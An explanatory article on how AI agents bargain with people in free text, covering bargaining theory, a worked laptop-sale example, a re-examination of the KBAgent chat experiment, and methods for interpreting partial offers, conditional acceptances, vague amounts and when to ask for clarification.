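# How an AI agent negotiates with a person in natural language: reading and answering counteroffers, partial changes and stated preferences

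## The parts of a negotiation and a worked example

Automated negotiation is research on software that bargains on someone's behalf. Before large language models, such software worked in what Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues call "structured, language-free environments" in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026). Programs exchanged offers in a fixed format, and a formula scored every possible deal. A language model can instead bargain with a person by email or chat. People who bargain that way rarely state every term. They name a price and forget the delivery date, or ask for "the same, but sooner", and the AI system has to work out what they have proposed before it can answer.

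The AI system that negotiates is the agent, and the individual or firm it negotiates for is its principal. The agent and the person on the other side always have some shared and some opposed interests. Osborne and Rubinstein (2005), in *Modeling Bargaining*, a set of game theory lectures, explain that both sides want an agreement, more than one agreement would benefit them both, and they differ over which one to choose. No agreement is made unless both consent.

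### Terms, packages and the sale of 40 laptops

Suppose an AI agent is selling 40 laptops for a dealer in refurbished computers, and the buyer is a person who purchases equipment for a school. They have to settle the price per laptop, the delivery time and the length of the warranty. Each of these is a term, which the research literature calls an "issue". A proposal that gives a value to every term is a package, so "€380 each, four weeks, two-year warranty" is a package and "€380 each" is not.

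The school values faster delivery and longer warranties, which cost the dealer money, but their value to the school differs from their cost to the dealer. All figures are per laptop.

| Option | Cost to the dealer | Extra value to the school |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery in four weeks | €0 | €0 |
| Delivery in two weeks | €10 | €30 |
| Delivery in one week | €20 | €35 |
| One-year warranty | €0 | €0 |
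| Two-year warranty | €15 | €10 |
| Three-year warranty | €35 | €15 |

The school values the basic package (four weeks and one year) at €390. The agent knows the middle column but not the right-hand column or the €390.

Researchers in this field usually model preferences by valuing each term separately and adding up the values. Keskin, Buzcu and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Affective Perception via Continual Learning in Human-Agent Negotiation*, give each side a weight for every term and a score between 0 and 1 for every option, then sum the products. This example uses values in euros instead because they are easier to follow. Adding values this way assumes that two weeks are worth €30 to the school whatever the warranty, which may not be true of real buyers.

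### Floors, surplus and the range of possible agreement

A side's outside option is what it can get without this deal. Negotiation teachers call it the BATNA, for "best alternative to a negotiated agreement". Say a trade buyer would take the laptops for €300 each, with only the basic warranty and no hurry. The dealer would then be worse off accepting anything under €300 net, meaning the price minus the cost of delivery and warranty. That €300 is the agent's floor, the worst result it may accept. The school's corresponding limit is €390, the most it would pay for the basic package rather than buy elsewhere.

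A floor is the minimum the agent can accept, while a target is the result it holds out for in the current round. In early trials for *LLMs at the Bargaining Table* (Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues, 2024), language models haggling over a price sometimes treated their minimum acceptable price as a target to aim near and compromise on. The researchers had to repeat in the instructions that the minimum was absolute.

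Surplus is how much better a deal is for one side than having no deal. If the school pays €365 per laptop with four-week delivery and a two-year warranty, the dealer nets €350 after paying €15 for the warranty, a surplus of €50. The school values this package at €400, so its surplus is €35. Together they are €85 better off per laptop than with no deal.

For the basic package, any price between €300 and €390 leaves both sides better off than no deal. This range is called the zone of possible agreement (ZOPA), and it changes with the terms. For four weeks and two years it runs from €315 to €400, and for two weeks and one year from €310 to €420. It can also be empty. If the school could buy equivalent machines elsewhere for €290, no price for the basic package would suit both sides, and the right outcome would be no deal.

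The agent can calculate the bottom of each range but has to guess the top, and the person has the opposite problem. This is hard to overcome because each side gains by misstating its own limit. Bergemann and colleagues cite a 1983 proof by Myerson and Satterthwaite that, when both limits are private, no voluntary procedure without an outside subsidy can, in general, guarantee that every worthwhile trade goes through.

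### Splitting the gain and enlarging it

The price does not affect the joint surplus, the two sides' combined gain, because every extra euro the dealer receives is a euro the school pays. The surplus depends only on delivery and warranty, and it equals the school's value for the package minus the dealer's costs minus the €300 floor.

| Joint surplus | One-year warranty | Two-year warranty | Three-year warranty |
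|---|---|---|---|
| Four weeks | €90 | €85 | €70 |
| Two weeks | €110 | €105 | €90 |
| One week | €105 | €100 | €85 |

Two weeks with a one-year warranty comes out highest, at €110. Going from four weeks to two costs the dealer €10 and is worth €30 to the school, a net gain of €20. Going from two weeks to one costs the dealer another €10 and is worth only €5 more to the school. Longer warranties aren't worthwhile, since even the second year costs the dealer €15 and the school would pay at most €10 for it.

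Suppose the package above (€365, four weeks, two years) changes to two-week delivery and a one-year warranty at the same price. For each laptop, the dealer saves €15 on the warranty and spends €10 more on delivery, so its surplus rises from €50 to €55. The school loses €10 in value from the shorter warranty but gains €30 from the faster delivery, so its surplus rises from €35 to €55. This is a Pareto improvement, a change that leaves at least one side better off and neither worse off. Over 40 laptops, the two sides gain €1,000 in total.

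Changing the price only divides a fixed gain between the two sides, which textbooks call distributive bargaining. Trading a year of warranty for a two-week speedup enlarges the gain, which they call integrative bargaining. *More Terms in Negotiation*, Rowe's handout for students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, uses the sale of a house as an example. The seller may not care about the curtains or the lawn furniture, while the buyer would be glad to have them. The buyer may not mind moving in later, which lets the seller's family finish the school year. Each concession matters less to the giver than to the receiver. Such trades require some knowledge of the other side's priorities as well as one's own, so a remark such as "speed matters more than the warranty" can be more useful to the agent than another price.

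Increasing the total gain doesn't determine how the two sides split it. *Expanding the Pie*, from the Program on Negotiation at Harvard Law School, includes a caution from Michael Wheeler of Harvard Business School that 70 percent of a small pie can be worth more than 50 percent of a slightly larger one. In the laptop example, 70 percent of €85 is €59.50, while half of €110 is €55. A dealer who expected to get 70 percent on the poorer terms would have a selfish reason to keep them. The better plan, if the agent can manage it, is to find the €110 package and then bargain over its price.

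In *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), 23 pairs of business school students negotiated a job offer with several terms, including salary, start date and location. Their deals achieved, on average, 87 percent of the highest possible joint surplus. The students had finished a negotiation course, so the figure for ordinary buyers may well be lower. Copies of OpenAI's GPT-5 negotiating with each other reached 96 percent, while copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, without extra scaffolding, reached 80 percent. On the same scale, the agent's terms of four weeks and two years are worth 77 percent, or €85 out of €110.

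### Taking turns: the alternating-offers protocol

A protocol is a set of rules about who may do what, and when. The standard protocol for two-sided bargaining comes from the economist Ariel Rubinstein. His *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (1982) analyses a version in which two players divide a pie of size 1. One player proposes a division. The other either accepts it, which ends the game, or rejects it and makes a new proposal, called a counteroffer. The players alternate in this way with no fixed end. When a sale has several terms, they take turns proposing whole packages. Keskin and colleagues use the protocol this way for a robot that negotiates with people, and every offer in their model assigns a value to every term.

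In Rubinstein's model, players want to finish because each round of delay multiplies a deal's value to them by a discount factor δ, which is less than 1. With δ = 0.9, a deal reached one round later is worth 90 percent of the same deal now.

Suppose, unrealistically, that the agent and the person both know the €110 is there and both have δ = 0.9. Let x be the share that whoever is proposing can expect to keep. If the agent proposes and the person refuses, the person becomes the proposer next round and can expect x, which is worth 0.9x today. So the agent must offer the person at least 0.9x, and has no reason to offer more. The two shares add up to the whole:

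x + 0.9x = €110, so x ≈ €57.89.

The person gets the other €52.11 and accepts at once. The price is €367.89 for two weeks and one year. If the person had proposed first, it would have been €362.11. In general, the proposer's fraction is 1/(1 + δ) when both are equally patient, and (1 − δ₂)/(1 − δ₁δ₂) when they aren't, where δ₁ belongs to the proposer and δ₂ to the responder. If the school's factor fell to 0.8 while the dealer's stayed at 0.9, the agent would keep about €78.57 of the €110. As both become perfectly patient, the advantage of going first disappears and the price approaches €365, an even split.

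In this model, the responder's bargaining power comes entirely from the right to counter. Osborne and Rubinstein show that if only one player can ever make offers and both lose from delay, that player gets everything, however impatient they are. The prediction also depends on how players lose from delay. Rubinstein showed that when each player loses a fixed amount per round instead of a percentage, a first proposer who loses less per round than the other player gets everything.

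Evidence from actual bargaining supports the theory's central idea, that patient bargainers get better deals. Backus and colleagues studied more than 25 million alternating-offer negotiations on eBay and, according to Bergemann and colleagues, found that more patient buyers got lower prices. Language models behave similarly if the rules are tight enough. Deng and colleagues had two copies of Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra trade a single item, and each message had to be an offer, an acceptance, a rejection, a counteroffer, or an end to the conversation. When both copies knew both limits, the seller's share of the gain stayed roughly constant as the researchers varied the seller's cost, and an instruction to be busy and close quickly moved the price as the theory predicts for impatience. The theory also predicts the constant share.

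People fit the theory less well. It assumes that bargainers care about the result and the time it takes, not how they got there. If the agent could make one final offer and proposed €419 for two weeks and one year, the model predicts that the school would accept, because it would still gain €1 per laptop. Osborne and Rubinstein point out that most people don't behave like this in experiments. Many refuse offers they find insulting, and many proposers don't want the whole gain, so results cluster around even splits and splits of two-thirds to one-third. Osborne and Rubinstein also note that real bargaining is often less structured than any such game.

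For an agent that reads email, the lack of structure matters as much as the lack of rationality. Under the protocol, every offer is complete, it is always clear whose turn it is, and a reply is an acceptance, a rejection or another complete offer, so neither side has to interpret the other's messages.

### The opening of the laptop sale

The agent opens at €380 per laptop, four weeks, two-year warranty. This offer would net the dealer €365, a surplus of €65, and leave the school a surplus of €20. The person doesn't accept, so the agent lowers the price to €365 on the same terms, which would net the dealer €350.

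Keskin and colleagues classify such moves by comparing each offer with the same side's previous one. The agent's move is a concession because it gave up €15 per laptop, or €600 on the order, and the school gained the same amount. The joint surplus stayed at €85. If the agent had gone from €380 to €365 and also changed to two weeks and one year, it would have given up €10 instead of €15, and the school would have gained €35. The agent could not have known this, since nobody had yet mentioned delivery.

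Then the person replies, "350, and we need them sooner." The person has given a price and asked for earlier delivery, but hasn't set a date or mentioned the warranty. A complete counteroffer would specify all three terms, so the agent could read this one as any of several different offers.

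## Why adding chat to a formal bargaining agent is not enough

An agent could handle "350, and we need them sooner" by adding a translator to older bargaining software. The translator would turn each message into a formal offer, and the software would reply as usual. In a 2013 study, researchers tested this with a hidden person as the translator, and the software got worse deals through chat than through menus. Understanding the messages was evidently not the only problem, though the cause is less certain than the researchers concluded.

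### What a protocol settles in advance

*Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026) reports a laboratory experiment in which people bargained with each other or with a GPT-based agent under a strict alternating-offers protocol. The two sides could make at most three offers in total to split 100 points, and both got nothing if the last offer was rejected. Neither side could revive an earlier offer, ask for something other than points, or accept with reservations.

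An email exchange has no such rules. The school's buyer could plausibly send any of the messages in this table during the laptop sale.

| Under the protocol | What the buyer might write | What the agent can't be sure of |
|---|---|---|
| Every offer covers every term | "350, and we need them sooner." | The delivery date and the warranty |
| Each message is one kind of move | "Could you do 350?" | Whether the school is offering €350 or asking a question |
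| The two sides take turns | "Is a three-year warranty possible?", sent before the agent has answered the €350 message | Whether the €350 now depends on the longer warranty |
| A rejected offer is gone | "Let's go back to the 365.", after the agent has proposed something else | Whether the dealer still has to honour €365 |
| The list of terms is closed | "Can you take our old laptops away too?" | What collection would cost the dealer |
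| Acceptance is a separate, explicit move | "Sounds good, I'll tell the head." | Whether the school has agreed to buy |

An offer can be good or unacceptable depending on the terms it leaves out. If "sooner" means two weeks and the school would settle for a one-year warranty, €350 nets the dealer €340. If it means one week and the school expects a three-year warranty, the dealer nets €295, which is €5 below the floor. Bargaining software can score either package, but it can't score a message that leaves these terms open.

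Some recent systems combine free text with a fixed format. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, had language models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba bargain with each other over supply contracts. Each offer had to state a quantity and a payment, and each reply had to be "accept" or "reject". The models could attach a short message to either, which might persuade the other side but could not change the terms. The payment was always the total for the order, so nobody could mistake it for a price per unit. In an email, the reader has to work out that "14,000" is the total for 40 laptops at €350 each. A dealer can impose this format on its own software, but not on a buyer who answers by email.

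### KBAgent with menus and with chat

The 2013 experiment used KBAgent, a program researchers had built to negotiate with people over several terms. *Human-Agent Decision-making* (Kraus, 2016) reports that KBAgent got significantly better deals than people playing the same role, on both sides of the negotiation. Its predecessor did so on only one side. The researchers tested both programs on a job offer and on a dispute between England and Zimbabwe over a tobacco treaty.

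KBAgent uses records of other people's past negotiations to estimate which offers a person is likely to make and accept. It ranks the possible packages by a score that reflects both sides' interests and offers the top one first. As the negotiation goes on, it moves down the list to packages that are worse for itself and better for the person. It accepts offers that clear a threshold, which changes over time and depends on what it has learned from the records. It proposes only complete packages and has no strategy for partial offers.

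Zuckerman, Segal-Halevi and colleagues (2013), in *Towards Automated Negotiation Agents that use Chat Interface*, had KBAgent play an employer and 32 students play the candidate. They negotiated six terms, with 1,296 possible agreements: salary, job description, company car, pension contribution, promotion track and working hours. Each session lasted up to 30 minutes, in two-minute rounds, and both sides lost points as time passed. If time ran out, the candidate got a standard contract. The students earned bonus course marks based on their scores.

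The researchers randomly assigned 16 students to build offers from drop-down menus and 16 to type in a chat box. In the chat version, a hidden person translated each message into KBAgent's formal language, which made it a "Wizard of Oz" experiment. For example, "I offer you a salary of 12,000" became an offer with only the salary filled in. When a sentence was ambiguous, the translator picked the likelier meaning.

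KBAgent therefore received formal moves from both groups and never had to interpret a sentence. The experiment also left out some of the differences between a protocol and a conversation. Even with menus, the two sides didn't have to take strict turns. Either side could make partial offers and send several messages in a round, including threats, promises and general remarks.

KBAgent averaged 484 points against students who used menus and 438 against students who used chat. The students averaged 398 with menus and 385 with chat, a difference small enough to be chance. So the students did not gain the points that KBAgent lost, and the two sides' combined score was lower with chat (823) than with menus (882).

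The chat users were still happier with the result than the menu users (3.95 against 3.1 on a five-point scale) and rated it fairer (4 against 3.26). Zuckerman and colleagues had expected the menus to help the students, since the menus limited the choices, listed the values in order and showed the score of each offer as the student built it. That running score may also have made the menu users more aware of what they were giving up, which would explain some of the difference in happiness.

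### How much of the gap partial offers explain

Chat sessions took longer, averaging 7.25 rounds against 5.05. To test whether the delay explained KBAgent's lower score, Zuckerman and colleagues added back the points each group had lost to time, which shrank the gap from 46 points to 28. They rejected delay as the explanation because the remaining gap was still statistically significant, but by their figures delay accounts for about 40 percent of the original gap. Most of the delay probably came from the study's use of a hidden translator, which took about 274 seconds per session, roughly the whole difference in length. An agent using a language model that translates in a second or two would not lose those points.

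The statistical evidence is also weaker than Zuckerman and colleagues report. They give a p-value below 0.01 for the 46-point gap, meaning that a gap at least this large would occur less than one time in a hundred if the interface made no difference. A standard t-test on their published averages and standard deviations gives about 0.03. For the 28-point gap they give a p-value below 0.05, and the same test gives about 0.07. The number of students may explain some of the discrepancy. They write that seven students in each group, or 35 percent, correctly guessed KBAgent's priorities, but seven is 35 percent of 20, not of 16. With 20 students per group, the p-values would be about 0.02 and 0.04.

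Their preferred explanation was partial offers. Chat users made about 2.4 of them per session, around 40 percent of all their offers, while menu users made hardly any. They cite earlier economic research that gave them some reason to expect this. Bac and Raff found that negotiating a complete package at once may be too complex for individual buyers, and Busch and Horstmann found that some people like to settle everything together while others prefer one thing at a time.

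The laptop sale shows how settling terms separately could hurt a seller more than it helps the buyer. Suppose the agent and the school agree on a price of €350 and leave the other terms for later. The school then asks for two-week delivery, and after that for a three-year warranty. Each request leaves the dealer above its floor, so the agent grants both. The dealer ends up with €305 net, a surplus of €5, and the school has a surplus of €85. Their joint surplus is €90, but it could have been €110. The third year of warranty costs the dealer €20 more than the second and is worth only €5 more to the school, but the agent can't charge for it because the price is already settled. A seller who discussed all three terms together could have refused the longer warranty or charged for it.

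To test this explanation, Zuckerman and colleagues reran the experiment with 24 new participants, 12 for each interface, and barred partial offers. Whenever a participant sent one, KBAgent answered that it preferred to discuss offers with all six terms. This time KBAgent averaged 458 points with menus and 414 with chat, and the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers took this as confirmation that partial offers had caused the gap.

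But the gap was still 44 points with partial offers barred, almost the same as the 46 in the original experiment. It was no longer statistically significant (the same t-test gives a p-value of about 0.23) because the groups were smaller and the scores more scattered, with standard deviations of 82 and 94 compared with 49 and 65 before. If partial offers had been the main cause, barring them should have made the gap much smaller. It shrank by only 2 points, but the margin of error on that change is roughly 80 points either way, so the data are consistent with partial offers explaining the whole gap or none of it.

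Two other details suggest noise. KBAgent's average against menu users fell by 26 points between the experiments, although the ban on partial offers should hardly have affected those users, who had rarely made them. The chat sessions were also longer again, at 9.4 rounds compared with 6.6. The time correction in the original experiment was about eight points per round, so the extra rounds would have lowered KBAgent's score by about 22 points, half of the new gap. The other half is somewhat smaller than the 28 points left over in the original experiment. That decrease might reflect a modest effect of partial offers, or no effect.

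The chat users' greater satisfaction also mostly disappeared under the ban. Chat users rated their happiness at 3.4 and menu users rated theirs at 3.3, and neither this difference nor the one in fairness was significant. Perhaps people had enjoyed being able to settle one thing at a time, but the groups were too small to be confident of this.

The partial-offer explanation may still be right. Kraus describes the same difficulty when software did the translating: people settled terms one by one while KBAgent kept proposing full packages. NegoChat, a successor designed to bargain term by term, scored better over chat than KBAgent. Whatever the cause, an agent that bargains in free text needs some way to answer partial offers, because about two in five chat offers were partial even though a complete offer was always possible. Zuckerman and colleagues recommend that the agent negotiate term by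 term or make explicit partial agreements. In theoretical work, M. Keith Chen argues that bargaining this way suits negotiations where one side is likely to walk out, and that complete packages are better when both sides have time to find a deal that benefits them both.

### Structured offers and language models

KBAgent's strategy was separate from its translator. A language model can read the message, choose a response and write it, so the 2013 result may not apply to language models. As Fu and colleagues summarise Chen and Huang's more recent *Haggling with a Bot* (2026), human retailers negotiated a wholesale price and a quantity with language models playing the supplier. In most conditions, the outcomes resembled those that earlier experiments had found between two people.

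The exception was when the retailers bore the inventory risk and the two sides could exchange only structured offers. In that case, the language models got higher wholesale prices and a larger part of the gain. Inventory risk is the risk of being left with unsold stock. *Push, Pull, or Both?*, by Davis, Katok and Santamaría, distinguishes push contracts, where the retailer bears this risk, from pull contracts, where the supplier does. If a shop orders 100 coats at €50 each and sells 80, the €1,000 of leftover coats is the shop's loss under a push contract and the supplier's under a pull contract.

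The software did better with structured offers in both experiments. KBAgent's extra points with menus did not come at the students' expense, but the language models' higher prices reduced the retailers' profits. One possible reason the retailers did worse is that a retailer who carries the risk of unsold goods can explain in a chat why a high price is hard to accept, but in a structured exchange can only reject the offer or name a lower price. This is a guess, and it would not explain why the 2013 students scored no better with chat.

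Liang and Xu add that Chen and Huang's language models needed guidance on their reservation profit, which is the agent's floor, to bargain stably. KBAgent had its scores and acceptance threshold built in, but a language model may negotiate fluently without reliably estimating what a deal is worth to its principal.

Liang and Xu's own experiments, with language models on both sides, suggest that structured offers don't always favour the seller. They compared negotiations that allowed free-text messages with negotiations that allowed only numbers. When OpenAI's GPT-5-mini played both buyer and seller, removing the text raised the buyer's share of the gain from 41.9 to 51.3 percent. With Google's mid-tier and flagship Gemini models, removing it raised the seller's share. If the same held against people, a dealer whose agent ran on GPT-5-mini would do better to let buyers write freely, and one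 using those Gemini models would do better to accept only numbers.

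## Turning a message into offers, conditions and preferences

Before an agent can answer "350, and we need them sooner", it has to represent the packages the person might mean, and any conditions on them, in a form it can calculate with. It can split the message into acts, attach values to them, resolve references to earlier offers, mark conditions, and then store vague amounts as ranges.

### Acts, values and references

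An act is a single move within a message, such as making an offer or asking a question. *NegoChat* (Rosenfeld, Zuckerman and colleagues, 2014) sorts people's messages into eight kinds of act: offer, accept, reject, append, insist, query, quit and greet. *The Negochat Corpus of Human-agent Negotiation Dialogues* (Konovalov, Artstein and colleagues, 2016) labels 105 job negotiations between people and the NegoChat agent, using the same acts except "append" and "insist". Neither list has an act for stating a preference. An agent that looks for trades between terms needs one, so the list below includes it.

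| Act | What the school's buyer might write | What the agent records |
|---|---|---|
| Offer | "350 with two-week delivery." | €350 and two weeks proposed, warranty not mentioned |
| Accept | "365 is fine." | €365 accepted, other terms unanswered |
| Reject | "Four weeks won't work." | Four-week delivery refused |
| Ask | "Do you do three-year warranties?" | A question, with no offer |
| Insist | "As I said, 350." | The €350 offer repeated |
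| State a preference | "Speed matters more than the warranty." | Delivery ranked above warranty, with no values |
| Leave | "We'll buy elsewhere." | Talks ended |

Most messages in the Negochat corpus needed one label, but 110 of the 1,484 needed several, and another 110, such as "hold on a minute", fitted none. The right label can also depend on what came before. "OK, let's move to pension fund" probably accepts an offer if it follows one, but after a rejection it only changes the subject.

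The message about the laptops contains an offer on price and a request for faster delivery. The €350 must be per laptop, because the agent's last price was per laptop and €350 for all 40 would be absurd. To interpret "sooner", the agent has to find the offer it refers to. Only the agent has mentioned delivery so far, and its latest offer was €365 per laptop, with delivery in four weeks and a two-year warranty, so "sooner" means in less than four weeks. The request also suggests that the school cares about speed, so the agent should record it both as a limit on delivery time and as a preference.

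### Questions that may be offers

In an example from Zuckerman and colleagues, an employer asks a candidate, "Can you agree to work for 12,000?" The employer may want to know whether the candidate would consider that salary in a later deal, or may be making an offer and expecting a yes or no that settles the salary. If the agent treats a question as an offer and accepts, it records an agreement that the employer never made. If it treats an offer as a question, it may give some information and leave a good offer unanswered. Questions and offers can also differ in legal effect.

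The same problem arises if the school's buyer writes "Could you do 350?", which could be a question or an offer. If the agent would refuse €350 on any terms, it can decline and propose something else in either case. If it would sell at €350 on some terms, it can reply, "Yes, with delivery in two weeks and a one-year warranty." That answers the question and gives a buyer who meant it as an offer specific terms to accept.

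Language models, at least older ones, are known to struggle with indirect requests like these. *Evaluating Large language models on Understanding Korean indirect Speech acts* (2025) reports that models understood indirect requests relatively poorly and attributes this to a strong reliance on literal meaning. Bergemann and colleagues avoided the ambiguity in their simulations by giving the bargaining software separate commands for making an offer and for sending a message, but an agent can't require a person writing by email to use such commands.

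### Terms the person leaves out

Suppose an agent playing a job candidate has just proposed a complete package, including a salary of 20,000 and a company car. The employer answers, "I suggest you work 9 hours as a QA" (a quality assurance job). This could be a partial offer that covers only hours and job, with the rest still to discuss. It could also change those two terms in the candidate's package and leave the others, including the salary and the car, as they were. If the agent replies "I agree", it has settled only two terms under the first reading, but the whole contract under the second.

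NegoChat treated such messages as partial offers and left a term empty until the two sides agreed on it. Konovalov and colleagues describe software that fills in a missing value from an earlier offer. If the agent has proposed working as a programmer and the employer writes "I reject the job position", the software takes "programmer" from the agent's offer. The employer named the term and left out only its value, so there is little doubt about what the value should be.

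A partial offer can be treated as the set of all packages consistent with what the person wrote. For example, "350 with two-week delivery" stands for three packages, one for each length of warranty. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja and Zimmermann, 2026) similarly interprets a contract as the set of behaviours that comply with it, and an under-specified contract as one that leaves several possible.

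These sets grow quickly. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on a car sale with ten terms. A buyer who named only the price and delivery date would leave open 810 combinations of model, colour, interior, warranty, service plan and accessories, not counting the down payment and trade-in. An agent can't ask about each combination, so it needs a default.

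When a message refers back to an earlier package with a phrase such as "the same, but", "instead" or "sooner", one reasonable default is for the agent to carry over the terms that the person didn't mention, and to leave them open otherwise. The agent should mark carried-over values as unconfirmed and write them out in its next message, so that the person can object.

### Conditions and alternatives

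Rosenfeld and colleagues give the example "I accept your salary offer, but only if you work for 10 hours". NegoChat stored this as an acceptance of the salary and an offer of 10 hours, without recording that one depended on the other. Its software also split sentences at punctuation marks, which made classification much more accurate but would cut the example at the comma, just before the condition. A later component converted the acceptance into an offer at the salary the agent had last proposed. The condition is still missing from that offer, so the agent has good reason to agree to its own figure and then bargain over the hours separately.

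A similar mistake could spoil the laptop sale. Suppose the buyer writes, "365 is fine, but only with two-week delivery." An agent that stores this as two separate acts would treat €365 as agreed and might then refuse the faster delivery or charge extra for it, even though the buyer accepted that price only with two-week delivery. The agent should store the conditional acceptance as one new offer, with €365 and two weeks available only together. If the two-year warranty carries over, this package nets the dealer €340, which may well be worth accepting.

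*Agreement Tracking for Multi-Issue Negotiation Dialogues* (Mannekote, Dorr and Boyer, 2023) studies negotiations that include the line "If you work 10 hours, I can offer you a 20% pension." The employer has offered a pension for a 10-hour day and hasn't said what pension a shorter day would bring. An agent shouldn't record 20 percent as a general offer. It also shouldn't record a refusal to pay 20 percent for eight hours, although the employer may well be hinting at one.

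People also offer alternatives. In the same negotiations, an employer asks whether the candidate would be comfortable with a salary of "60 or 90k". The format used by Mannekote and colleagues can't represent this because it allows only one value per term in an offer. Konovalov and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation, giving the example of a company car in return for either a longer day or a smaller pension. An agent can store each alternative as a separate offer and note that the person will agree to only one.

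Some conditions concern events after the deal, such as "365, but 5 percent off if they arrive late". Sajja and Zimmermann represent these as obligations that depend on what has happened so far. In their simulated supply contracts, language models rarely proposed such clauses without prompting, even where they could have improved the contract. An agent that records only price, delivery and warranty would lose the late-delivery discount, so it also needs a field for such conditions.

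### Vague amounts and general preferences

"Sooner" gives a direction but no date. Converting such words directly into a number is risky. In *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?*, Tabach (2026) asked Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, to increase the share of working time spent on innovation, describing the size of the increase with ten words from "slightly" to "drastically". At its most deterministic setting, the model typically chose 50 percent for "slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly", and only 45 percent for "moderately". When Tabach told it the current share, that number affected the answer far more than the word did. From a starting share of 75 percent, all ten words led to 80 percent.

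The model reproduced exact numbers perfectly, so its errors came from interpreting the vague words. Tabach tested one model and didn't compare it with people, who may also disagree about what "somewhat" means. An agent that turns "a bit under 365" into €355 has still invented a figure. It would do better to record "less than €365, probably not by much" along with the original words.

People don't always mean exact numbers literally either. In *CogGym* (2026), 66 people read that a man named Fred bought a laptop and said it cost $51. Given ten possible prices, they put about 19 percent of the probability on $51 and much of the rest on prices such as $500 and $1,000. Google's Gemini put 100 percent on $51, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 put about 80 percent. If the school's buyer typed "35 each" after a discussion of prices near €350, a human seller would suspect a missing zero, while a model that took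 the number literally might treat it as an insulting offer. Comparing each new number with the previous offers would catch such slips.

General preferences need their own format because they contain no values. *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation* (2026) describes using a language model to reduce each remark to a target and a stance. The target is a term, an option, or a comparison between two terms or two options, and the stance is an attitude such as "prefer" or "oppose". For example, "Speed matters more than the warranty" becomes a comparison between delivery and warranty, with delivery preferred. The remark should not change any offer on record. The method assumes that people are broadly truthful, but a buyer has some reason to misstate preferences.

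### When to ask what the person meant

The buyer's "350, and we need them sooner" leaves open two delivery times and three warranties. The table shows what the dealer would net per laptop in each case.

| Net to the dealer at €350 | One-year warranty | Two-year warranty | Three-year warranty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | €340 | €325 | €305 |
| One week | €330 | €315 | €295 |

Carrying over the two-year warranty gives €325 or €315, depending on the delivery time. The one-year warranty with two-week delivery gives €340. If the agent's target in this round is €336, only the €340 reading is acceptable, and the default for unmentioned terms would not select it.

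If the target were €345, every reading of the message would fall short of it, so an agent that planned the same counteroffer for every reading could send it without finding out what the buyer meant. With a target of €336, the agent should accept on one reading and counter on the others. It therefore has a reason to ask only when the possible meanings call for different replies.

In *What Is a Clarification?*, Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026) apply a similar principle to factual questions. They treat two ways of spelling out a question as equivalent if both lead to the same answer. "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" needs clarifying because Sterling Holloway did in the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson did in the 2016 film. Two differently worded questions about who voiced the snake in the 1967 film count as the same interpretation.

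A difference in replies isn't quite enough reason to ask a question, because asking takes time and patience. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes REVOIR, a method that asks only when the expected result of acting after an answer, minus the burden of asking and answering, is greater than the expected result of acting now.

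The laptop sale shows how small the gain can be. Suppose the agent puts a 30 percent chance on two weeks with a one-year warranty, and that carrying on bargaining is worth €336 to it, the same as its target. Without asking, its best move is to counter, which is worth €336. If it asks, it has a 30 percent chance of finding a deal worth €340 and otherwise counters as before:

0.3 × €340 + 0.7 × €336 = €337.20

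The answer is worth €1.20 per laptop, or €48 on the whole order. If the chance were only 5 percent, the answer would be worth €8 on the whole order, and a question that annoyed the buyer or delayed the sale by a day could easily cost more.

The agent can often get the same benefit without a separate question by proposing the reading it would accept: "We can do €350 with delivery in two weeks and a one-year warranty." The buyer can then agree or correct it. REVOIR takes the possibility of later correction into account. When simulated users could correct a wrong answer, it asked fewer questions and needed fewer clarifications overall.

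But REVOIR assumes that the user and the assistant want the same result. A buyer and seller want different prices, and the buyer can answer a question strategically. "Which warranty would you like?" invites the school to ask for three years, even if it hardly cares about the warranty. A complete proposal avoids this, but it reveals that the dealer would take €350 on those terms. A direct question is better when no proposal would resolve the doubt, as with the message "Sounds good, I'll tell the head."

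The agent should never answer an ambiguous message with just "Deal". One reading in the table, one week and three years, is below the dealer's floor. Even if every reading were acceptable, the two sides could believe they had agreed to different things.

### How accurately software reads single messages

NegoChat's language software started with 58 handwritten training sentences, one for each combination of act and value it could recognise, and identified exactly the right set of acts in 18 percent of sentences. Rosenfeld and colleagues then let the agent chat with students and online workers while a developer corrected its readings and retrained the software. With 775 labelled sentences, accuracy reached 72 percent.

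In the actual experiment, accuracy fell to 56 percent, or 305 of 540 sentences, even leaving out sentences the agent had no way to represent, such as "What is your work experience?" The same software was 64 percent accurate on messages to KBAgent, the older agent that proposes only complete packages. People wrote about 28 sentences each to NegoChat and 11 to KBAgent. Rosenfeld and colleagues attribute the difference in accuracy to the wider range of language people used with NegoChat, which discussed terms individually and made counteroffers.

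They also measured the effect of better reading, though only with KBAgent. Half of 42 online workers negotiated through the automatic reader alone. For the other half, a human expert corrected its readings before they reached KBAgent. With corrections, KBAgent's average score rose from 469 to 481, the average time to agreement fell from 768 seconds to 670, and the workers' happiness with the result rose from 2.7 to 3.3 out of 5.

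Rosenfeld and colleagues take this as a sign that better language software would improve results further. This is plausible, but a standard t-test on their published figures gives a p-value of about 0.5 for the score and 0.35 for the time. Only the increase in happiness is close to significant, at about 0.05. With 21 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real benefit, and it gives little indication of how large one would be.

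Later researchers got better results on similar job negotiations. Konovalov and colleagues trained a classifier that had an F1 score of 0.78 out of 1 when they pooled all labels, but 0.45 when they gave each label equal weight, because it was much worse at rare acts. An F1 score combines the share of the classifier's labels that were correct with the share of correct labels it found. Mannekote and colleagues trained a small language model on only ten negotiations, and it identified the acts and values in 74 percent of single messages. Tracking what the two sides had agreed over a whole conversation was much harder.

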